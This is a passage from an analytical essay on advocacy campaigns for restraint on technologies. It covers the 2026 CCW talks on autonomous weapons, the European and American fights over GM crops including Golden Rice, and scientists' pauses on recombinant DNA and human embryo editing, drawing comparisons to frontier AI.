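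According to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair told delegates that its task since 2023 had been to "consider and formulate", by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging what kind it would be. The group worked on a draft known as the rolling text and adopted its final report in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the outcome as an agreement by nearly 130 countries on a text defining the weapons. This was progress, because the definition had been in dispute since the talks began, but campaigners complained that the leading countries were stalling. The ICRC (2026) thought the draft was now detailed enough to work from, and asked governments to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

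Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to do that, with 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans.

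The details below depend heavily on the account of Magnus Løvold, who followed the conference closely, because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. News agencies and the Swiss government confirm the outcome.

The conference lost time before it began discussing autonomous weapons. Diplomats had expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. Even so, by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

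Then delegates began to edit Schialer's proposal. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) records the successive versions.

| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | negotiate | a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
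| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate, by consensus | an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | elaborate, by consensus | an instrument |

A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, and it binds the governments that ratify it. An instrument can be a protocol or a political declaration, which binds nobody. In diplomatic usage, to negotiate means to bargain over a text that governments intend to adopt. The expert group already had the task to "consider and formulate". The added phrase "by consensus" made explicit that any government could stop the work at any point.

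On Thursday evening both wordings were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed. Delegates had also added that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Friday's "framework protocol" was an attempt at a compromise, but hardly anyone seemed to know what it meant, because the CCW is itself a framework with five protocols.

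During the night the treaty's supporters repeatedly gave way. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would become a protocol, then dropped that presumption. At 2 a.m. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. By 3:30 both terms were gone from the text.

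The supporters made nearly all the concessions because they had more to lose. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without a new one the talks would have ended, which was acceptable to Russia but not to the supporters. Under a consensus rule, the government that is happiest with no agreement has the most bargaining power. The 98 supportive states could not override an objection, and each concession still left them with a text slightly better than none.

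Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions that would let him agree to any negotiations. Publicly, Russia maintained that existing law already covers the weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Because Russia opposed a treaty mandate to the end, nobody learned whether the United States would have blocked one on its own. The same forum adopted the blinding laser protocol in 1995 only after the United States dropped its opposition.

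Participants described the result very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (quoted in ABC News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

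The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, because the experts are now to write an instrument by 2028 instead of working on elements of one. But it is a defeat for most governments, which had asked for more. At the end of 2028 the members will have to decide whether the text is binding, and Russia and the United States will each be able to block a binding one.

### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concluded that governments that want rules must now pursue them elsewhere. A willing government could invite others to a separate negotiation, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Or the General Assembly could vote to open a treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That conference adopted the treaty with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

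Campaigners were complaining about the CCW by 2019, but they kept working through it, for much of that time because they had no better option. In 2020 the campaign counted 30 CCW members in favour of a ban, not far short of the number that wanted a mine ban when Canada issued its invitation. But they were a weaker group. Most were developing countries, and Austria was the only European Union member. Canada and Norway, the sponsors of the earlier treaties, kept fairly quiet. For this reason, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW.

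The CCW also included the United States, Russia and China, the countries that mattered most. Giving up mines had protected a country's own farmers, but giving up autonomous weapons does not protect anyone from an enemy's drones. Governments such as France and Germany therefore had reason to prefer the CCW to a forum without those three countries. The 2026 deadline probably also delayed a move to another forum, since it gave the CCW a fixed date by which to succeed or fail.

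The coalition is stronger now. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on the talks on behalf of 44 countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. A year later the campaign counted 98 states, about half the world's governments and well over the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But that total includes governments that are only open to negotiating, and some of them may mean negotiating in the CCW. Signing a treaty that the United States opposes would be a bigger commitment.

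The case for leaving the talks is that delay makes a ban harder to agree. Guterres and others pressed for rules before the weapons became common, and each year of talks gives armies more time to buy them, train with them and plan around them. After that, a ban would require armies to give up weapons they already use. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still set a standard, limit exports by its members and make the weapons more embarrassing to use.

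How much that would be worth is uncertain, given how the stigma on mines and cluster munitions has held up in Ukraine. The war has also made some European governments warier of arms treaties. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland were all leaving the landmine treaty, and of these only Finland joined the 2025 paper. Governments that fear Russia may still support limits on autonomous weapons, but fewer may be willing to sign a treaty.

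### What campaigners gained without a treaty

The campaign has changed what governments say. Before 2013 no international body had autonomous weapons on its agenda, and now every major military power has a stated position on them. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. According to *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the UN disarmament office's account of a meeting in New York, many states now prioritize a binding instrument that ensures meaningful human control. If a government calls a separate negotiation, its delegates will already have a definition and a draft to work from, both debated for a dozen years.

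There is much less evidence of changed behaviour. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons two days after Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, too soon for the report to have caused it. The directive requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before the armed forces develop or field them, but does not prohibit them. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armies had, in a few places, used drones capable of striking independently, but that such use was not yet widespread. Their limited use may owe more to the limits of the technology than to the campaign.

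Campaigners' one clear success with a company did not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Members of Sharkey's committee organised an open letter from academics supporting the employees. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its published principles.

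## How campaigners stopped genetically modified crops in Europe but not in the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, often by inserting a gene from another species, to give them a trait that ordinary breeding could not easily produce. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and within ten years GM varieties made up most of the country's soybeans, cotton and maize. In the European Union (EU), environmental and consumer groups got almost every large supermarket chain to drop GM ingredients in 1998 and 1999, and sympathetic governments held up new approvals for about five years. EU farmers still grow hardly any GM crops.

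The campaign against genetically modified crops is a closer match for frontier AI than the weapons campaigns, which asked governments to give up something that only armies used. It opposed a civilian product that large companies were eager to sell and that had not visibly hurt anyone. It also succeeded in Europe without a treaty. But its critics accuse it of causing deaths by keeping a vitamin-enriched rice from children who needed it.

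### Why the companies expected quick acceptance

Most GM crops of the 1990s had one of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants, such as Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, survive a weedkiller that kills the weeds around them. Insect-resistant plants make a protein that poisons certain caterpillars and comes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Both traits saved farmers work or money but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit in taste or price.

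The companies had reasons for confidence. Diabetics had used insulin from modified bacteria since 1982 with little protest. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, reports that 73% of Americans supported the technology in 1995, and that the area under GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. The first GM foods also sold reasonably well. Shoppers bought the Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in the United States in 1994, but it lost money because its makers, who were geneticists, packed their trucks badly. In Britain, Zeneca labelled its cans of tomato paste "genetically altered", and they outsold every competitor in the summer of 1996.

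According to Messer's review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, industry leaders thought they had to win over farmers, regulators and Wall Street, and gave much less thought to the people who would eat the crops, especially those in other countries.

When European groups needed a case against GM food in 1996, American activists and academics had already worked out much of it. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement to a few left-leaning Americans who began criticising genetic engineering in the 1970s, before any products were on sale. They had little money, no powerful allies and no lasting victories, but they developed arguments about safety, patents and corporate control, and got to know activists abroad.

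### How European opinion turned

On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and was killing them. It had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. The crisis made Europeans distrust official promises about food, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

That autumn the first American shipments containing Roundup Ready soybeans reached European ports. Only about 2% of the American crop was modified, but traders had mixed it with the rest and refused to separate it. Manufacturers put soya in a large share of processed foods, including bread and margarine, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating modified soya or avoid it. Zeneca's customers, by contrast, had chosen a labelled product. Greenpeace, which had the fame and the staff to act as a gatekeeper, sent activists to block the ships.

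In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how newspapers went within a day from celebrating a world first to writing about Hitler's dream. Dolly and mad cow disease were both trigger events, which suddenly raised public concern. Neither involved GM crops, so a trigger event does not have to involve the technology that people end up fearing.

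EU surveys show the change. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Researchers counted people as "decided" if their four answers fitted one of three common patterns. The table shows the percentage of decided people who opposed GM food, calculated from the percentage of supporters published in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

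| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 88 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 80 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 75 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 71 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 58 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 52 |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | 55 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 46 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 52 |

Among the decided public in the EU, opposition to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. These figures exaggerate the hostility, because about half the people interviewed were not counted as decided. As a share of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. The main change was a loss of support, and many former supporters did not become opponents.

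The survey dates also complicate the usual story about mad cow disease. The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, more than six months after the British announcement, so the first column already includes any immediate shock. The later rise must have come from a slower loss of trust or from later events, including Dolly, the soybeans and the campaign. Austria and Denmark were already hostile in 1996. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, points out that the national controversies broke out at almost the same time, which suggests that Europeans were reacting to shared events as well as to local campaigners.

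People did not turn against biotechnology in general, and went on supporting genetic tests and medicines from modified bacteria even when they thought these carried some risk. Many supporters of GM food shared the campaigners' unease, and half of those who saw no risk in it agreed that it threatened the natural order. Gaskell concluded that GM food was vulnerable because people saw little use in it, and people accept a risk when they can see what they get in return.

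### Why supermarkets gave way

In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger rivals followed over the next year. In one week in April 1999, Tesco, Britain's biggest supermarket, and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé all said they would stop using GM ingredients. According to Mohorčich, virtually every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe eventually did the same.

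The sociologist Rachel Schurman tried to explain why a rich industry lost so quickly. Scholars of social movements usually study how open a government is to pressure, and Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argued that they should study the target industry in the same way. She used the term "industry opportunity structure" for the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that make it easier or harder for a movement to change what companies do.

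Seed companies sell to farmers, farmers to grain handlers, handlers to food manufacturers, and manufacturers to supermarkets. Each depends on its customers, so when supermarkets refuse an ingredient, manufacturers stop using it, handlers stop buying the crop, and farmers stop buying the seed. Campaigners therefore did not have to persuade Monsanto, which had spent too much on the technology to abandon it.

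Two decades of mergers had left Europe with a few big supermarket chains that could dictate terms to manufacturers. The chains competed on quality as much as on price and sold many products under their own names, so a scandal about an ingredient would damage them as well as the manufacturer. They had almost nothing to gain from GM soya, and they could buy ordinary soybeans from Brazil, where farmers could not yet legally plant GM varieties. Monsanto did little to win them over, and many came to see it as an arrogant supplier that caused them trouble.

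Gaskell agrees that the chains withdrew GM products to protect their competitive position, and not mainly because they thought the food was unsafe. But people in his British focus groups took the withdrawal as proof of danger, and complained that they had been eating unsafe things for years without being told. The supermarkets were giving in to public worry but also increased it, which makes it hard to say whether shoppers or supermarkets led the change, especially since the second survey took place after most of the withdrawals.

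Schurman's theory explains why the industry gave way so fast once the public was alarmed, but not why the public became alarmed. It is still the most useful idea in this literature for campaigners, because it implies that they should target the company that can most easily do without a product instead of the one that makes it. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets, since the businesses that buy it generally expect to profit from it.

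### How a minority of governments stopped approvals

Under 1990 EU rules, a company needed EU-wide approval to sell a GM crop, and national governments could object. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize although most governments opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, using a clause that allowed a temporary ban if new evidence pointed to a risk. France also restricted approved crops. According to a Reuters report (Mann 1999), the EU's scientific committee had found no new evidence to justify Austria's bans by December 1999, but the Commission was in no hurry to go to court.

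Campaigners targeted the approval process. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth identified the governments most likely to object, then gave their regulators scientific papers and put them in touch with scientists critical of GM crops. One activist later said that the companies had sent in sketchy applications because they expected no trouble. Each objection led to requests for more data, and approvals stalled. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998.

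The EU's environment ministers argued for 20 hours at a meeting in June 1999. The Independent reported that they rejected a French call for a formal moratorium after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then declared that they would use their powers to prevent new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, six other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, made a milder statement asking for stricter controls.

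Five of the fifteen governments were enough to block a crop because countries' votes had different weights. Approval needed 62 of 87 votes, so 26 could block it, and the five held 30. In four of the five countries, more than 60% of people with an opinion opposed GM food. The Commission could still have approved crops itself when governments were deadlocked, as it had in 1997, but did not want to repeat that experience.

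Deadlock in the CCW helped Russia, which opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Brussels it favoured the campaigners, because a GM crop was illegal until governments approved it. A company that releases an AI model without needing permission benefits from deadlock, as Russia did.

*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, calls the campaigners' victory over the Commission a rare achievement that depended on peculiar circumstances. That seems right, because mad cow disease, an unlabelled import and an approval system that a minority could block came together within three years.

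### Why the same arguments achieved less in the United States

American campaigners used much the same arguments as European ones and had started earlier. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) found that the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food in the late 1990s, while the American one had a negligible impact. By 2006, GM varieties made up almost 90% of American soybeans, 83% of cotton and 60% of maize.

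Part of the reason is legal. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to judge new foods by their properties rather than by how they were made, so most GM foods needed neither special approval nor a label. European law treated genetic modification as a reason for scrutiny in itself, whether the result was a slow-ripening tomato or a weevil-resistant cotton. The United States also had no equivalent of the European approval vote, which a few opponents could block.

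The American food chain was also harder for campaigners to pressure. Grain handlers and food manufacturers were more concentrated than the shops, and shops competed more on price. Most GM maize and soya went into animal feed, oil or syrup, so few people saw a GM product on a shelf. When opposition grew in 1999, about half of American soybeans were already GM, and a company that wanted to avoid them would have had to pay for separate storage and transport. American opinion also shifted less. The share of consumers who said they would be less likely to buy food modified to resist insects rose only from 23% in 1997 to 27% in 1999.

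The American campaign won in a few cases, which support Schurman's explanation. Monsanto had sold an insect-resistant potato since 1995. Fast-food chains, worried about protests over their french fries, told their suppliers they did not want it, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001. In 2004 the company shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Asia. Americans ate GM syrup without complaint. Potatoes and wheat differed from syrup because a few well-known buyers could easily refuse them while the crops were still rare or not yet on sale. Campaigners also got Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay to drop GM ingredients in 1999, but these companies made up a small part of the market.

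The movement's best opportunity seemed to come in September 2000, when a coalition of American groups bought taco shells, had them tested and announced that they contained StarLink. Regulators had approved this GM maize only for animals, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. Manufacturers recalled some 300 products. Aventis, the company behind StarLink, cancelled the maize's registration and helped to buy back the crop, and Japan and South Korea reduced their purchases of American maize.

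The StarLink case showed that companies could not reliably keep animal feed out of human food, as critics had said. Regulators stopped approving GM crops for feed alone. But the government's disease control agency tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. American farmers kept planting more GM maize, and Congress did not require labels at the time. In 2012 California's voters narrowly rejected a labelling measure after its opponents outspent its supporters by about five to one. Federal law has required disclosure since 2022, but companies may use a code that shoppers have to scan. A scandal about GM food therefore changed less in the United States than two unrelated scandals had changed in Europe. This was probably because American shops did not reject the whole technology, and no government body held a vote in which opponents could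 exploit the alarm.

### What happened to fields, firms and research

In 2016 farmers around the world planted 185 million hectares of GM crops, about 72 million of them in the United States. The total has since passed 200 million. The EU allowed only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, which Spanish farmers grew on roughly 100,000 hectares. The Commission had also approved a potato for industrial starch in 2010, but its maker, BASF, stopped selling it two years later. Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) reports that in June 2005 ministers kept national restrictions in place by voting down all eight Commission proposals to lift them. Since 2015 EU law has allowed governments to forbid cultivation without proving a risk, and seventeen countries and several regions soon did so.

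The victory was narrower than these figures suggest, because the EU never stopped importing GM crops. It buys about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed animals. Shops do not have to label meat, milk and eggs as coming from animals fed GM crops. European campaigners kept GM plants out of local fields and GM ingredients out of shops, but European demand still helps support GM farming in Brazil, Argentina and the United States.

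Large companies retreated for a time. Schurman and Munro note that three of the world's largest life sciences firms put their agricultural divisions up for sale between 1999 and 2001. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the protests forced firms to cut their investment and concentrate on a few crops. The protests were probably not the only cause, since farm prices were low in those years and drug companies were shedding less profitable businesses anyway.

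*From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies and the wider movement against biotechnology, gives better evidence of how protest affects a firm. It found that protest weakened the managers who favoured biotechnology in arguments they were already having with colleagues, divided senior executives and made investment look less certain. Some companies then shifted money away from projects in Germany, but others did not, depending on how they made decisions.

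Research in Europe also declined. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by roughly three quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, estimate that European approval can raise the cost of developing a crop to several tens of millions of euros, which effectively limits the market to large multinationals. Many campaigners had objected above all to corporate control of food, but the rules they won made it harder for universities and small companies to compete with large corporations.

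### The trade ruling and the new rules on gene editing

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but the WTO panel found that the EU had applied one in practice from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The panel ruled that this had caused undue delay, and that the national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments. It did not examine whether GM products were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale (*From 800 pages to 1*, 2006).

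The ruling changed little. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, once its new labelling and tracing rules were in place. According to WTO (2010), the EU counted 34 authorisations since the start of the case, while the United States complained that delays continued. Most of these approvals covered imports rather than cultivation. No trade panel could make supermarkets stock a product or shoppers buy it, so the campaign's commercial success was less open to legal challenge than the moratorium.

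The more serious challenge came from gene editing, a new technology. Tools such as CRISPR let scientists make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA, often without adding a foreign gene. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the GMO law. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain subject to the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

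The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. These will be exempt from most GMO requirements, although seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. These still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and governments may ban their cultivation. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a plant cannot enter category 1 if the edit makes it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Those were the two traits companies tried to sell to Europe in the 1990s. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

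*New GMOs* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports opponents' complaint that the European Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Opponents had kept Europe's rules largely intact for a quarter of a century, but they could not attach all of the stigma of older GM crops to the newer method. Its supporters had learned to offer benefits that shoppers and voters could see, and they promoted it with Parliament's examples of low-gluten wheat and drought-resistant crops. Older GM crops remain as restricted as before.

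### The evidence on safety

Campaigners had warned that GM food might be poisonous, cause allergies or do harm that would take decades to appear. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The American National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than non-GM foods. The Academies were more critical of the effects on farming, because overuse of one weedkiller had produced resistant weeds. In an American survey published in 2015, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public thought GM food was safe.

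Concern about food safety did more than concern about the environment to win the campaign public support. In 1999 Europeans were roughly neutral about growing GM crops but strongly opposed to GM food. Campaigners had reasonable arguments about patents, labels and the power of a few companies, and in 1996 they could fairly say that scientists had studied the crops for only a short time. But supermarkets acted because of fears about food safety, which later evidence supported least. A campaign can succeed even if its claims are wrong, so the moratorium is not evidence that the danger was real.

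Farmers also missed out on gains. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, two German agricultural economists, combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had on average reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%, with larger gains in developing countries. European farmers already had high yields, so they probably gave up less than that. The main dispute about losses concerns poorer countries.

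### Golden Rice

In 2000 Ingo Potrykus of Zurich and Peter Beyer of Freiburg announced Golden Rice, which makes beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice was the answer to the charge that GM crops benefited only companies. Its inventors arranged for poor farmers to have it free of royalties, but 26 years later hardly any have grown it.

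Critics of the campaign blame Greenpeace and its allies for delaying golden rice. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its opposition, and suggested that the delay might amount to a crime against humanity. The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million life years since 2002 because of the delay. This figure includes years of disability as well as years lost to early death. If a child's death counts as 30 to 65 life years, depending on how one discounts the future, 1.4 million life years is equivalent to roughly 20,000 to 50,000 deaths. This would be a terrible toll, but it is far below the millions of deaths that some of Greenpeace's critics quote.

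The estimate assumes that the rice was ready in 2002 and only politics held it back. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, a researcher on farming and development, disputed this in 2016. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that Greenpeace mocked it by calculating how many kilograms an adult would have to eat each day. Scientists at the company Syngenta produced a version with up to 23 times as much in 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers wanted. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines reported that its leading candidate yielded less than the local rice, so it had to continue with a different line. Activists destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several. Meanwhile, vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, as the government handed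 out supplements and companies fortified food, so the rice would have saved fewer lives than the early estimates implied.

Potrykus responded to this kind of argument by blaming regulation for the technical delays. Scientists needed permission for every outdoor trial, and the cost of approval forced them to choose one line of the plant before they knew how it would perform in a field. His argument has some merit, and campaigners had helped bring about those rules. But strict rules cannot explain why the early rice had too little beta-carotene. Technical problems probably caused most of the delay before about 2017.

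The later delay is easier to attribute. Whatever the deficiency rate in the Philippines, campaigners bear much of the responsibility for the years lost after 2024. Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021, and farmers harvested a first crop in 2022. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to the Supreme Court, which in 2023 issued a writ that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant aubergine. It held that scientists disagreed on whether the plants were safe, and ordered the government to stop planting until the developers could prove that they were. The Supreme Court had halted trials of the aubergine on similar grounds in 2015, then set that decision aside the next year because the trials were already over. Food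 regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem with Golden Rice before the 2024 ruling.

### Refusals of food aid

In 2002 drought and failed harvests left millions of people in southern Africa short of food, and the United States sent maize, some of it GM. Several governments accepted the maize only in milled form, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia, where nearly three million people needed help, refused it even as flour, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison.

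Zambian officials gave two reasons. They doubted that the maize was safe for people who ate little else, and they feared that GM pollen would spread to local fields and the country would lose its exports to Europe. Mohorčich describes the second worry as common among poor countries that sold food to Europe, and says the controversy in Europe became a reason for suspicion elsewhere. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in its WTO complaint that Europe's moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict GM imports and hold back research.

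American officials had exports to defend, but the influence they described was real. European shoppers who rejected GM food could buy something else at almost no extra cost, but hungry Zambians could not. The harm done by Zambia's refusal is less clear. The World Food Programme found other grain for the country, though more slowly, and the next harvest was good. Nobody has reliably established how many people died because the government turned the maize away.

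## Calls for restraint on gene drives, embryo editing and mirror life

The groups that fought GM crops worked from outside the companies and laboratories that developed the crops. Biologists have also asked one another to hold back on the first gene-splicing experiments in 1974, on editing human embryos from 2015, and on mirror-image bacteria in 2024. NGOs have campaigned against gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through wild populations. In each case, those asking for restraint were mostly worried about harm that had not happened yet. The scientists could begin by stopping their own work, but the NGOs had to win a vote or persuade a government.

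### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 scientists could join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

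The signers admitted that the risks were potential, not demonstrated. But the signers included the inventors of the main techniques, only a few laboratories could do the work, and no company was selling anything made with it. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, and replaced it with safety precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more tightly sealed laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them two years later as the feared hazards did not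 appear.

Stopping therefore delayed the scientists by a few months, and they could still prepare to make money from their work. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique of two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This narrow focus is probably why the meeting reached agreement in four days, but it gave people outside the room no reason to accept the result. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. Kennedy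 was right that the public should have had a say, but the Cambridge panel reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

The guidelines have outlasted the worry that produced them. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026), so the agency never needed a law to impose them. In August 2026, fifty years after introducing them, NIH proposed a broader policy covering all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

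### The first gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's genes changes the DNA that the resulting child will pass on. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made this look feasible, and several groups of scientists, one including Berg, urged colleagues not to attempt it in patients. That October UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended allowing changes to the human genome only for medical reasons and only if they did not alter descendants' genes, according to UN News (2015). In December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

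In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, despite calls for restraint, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The evidence of danger was better than in 1974, because laboratory work on embryos had already shown that CRISPR could cut DNA in the wrong place and leave some cells edited and others not. The medical benefit was slight, since doctors already had safe ways to keep an HIV-positive father from infecting his child. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

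In March 2019 Berg and 17 others, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted each government to pledge not to allow births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Research could continue on embryos that would not be implanted. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier, did not sign, and others in the field preferred strict conditions to a moratorium. The dispute was partly about wording, because neither side wanted anyone to repeat He Jiankui's experiment soon.

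Governments never agreed on a global moratorium, but many had stricter national rules. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. China made it a crime in 2021. These bans required little sacrifice, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

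He Jiankui's case shows that even if almost all scientists obey an appeal from colleagues, one who wants to be first can still do the experiment. Investors could be a harder problem. In 2025 American start-ups announced plans to work towards heritable editing, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million. They can't legally test it in the United States, because since 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications.

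### Gene drives at the biodiversity convention

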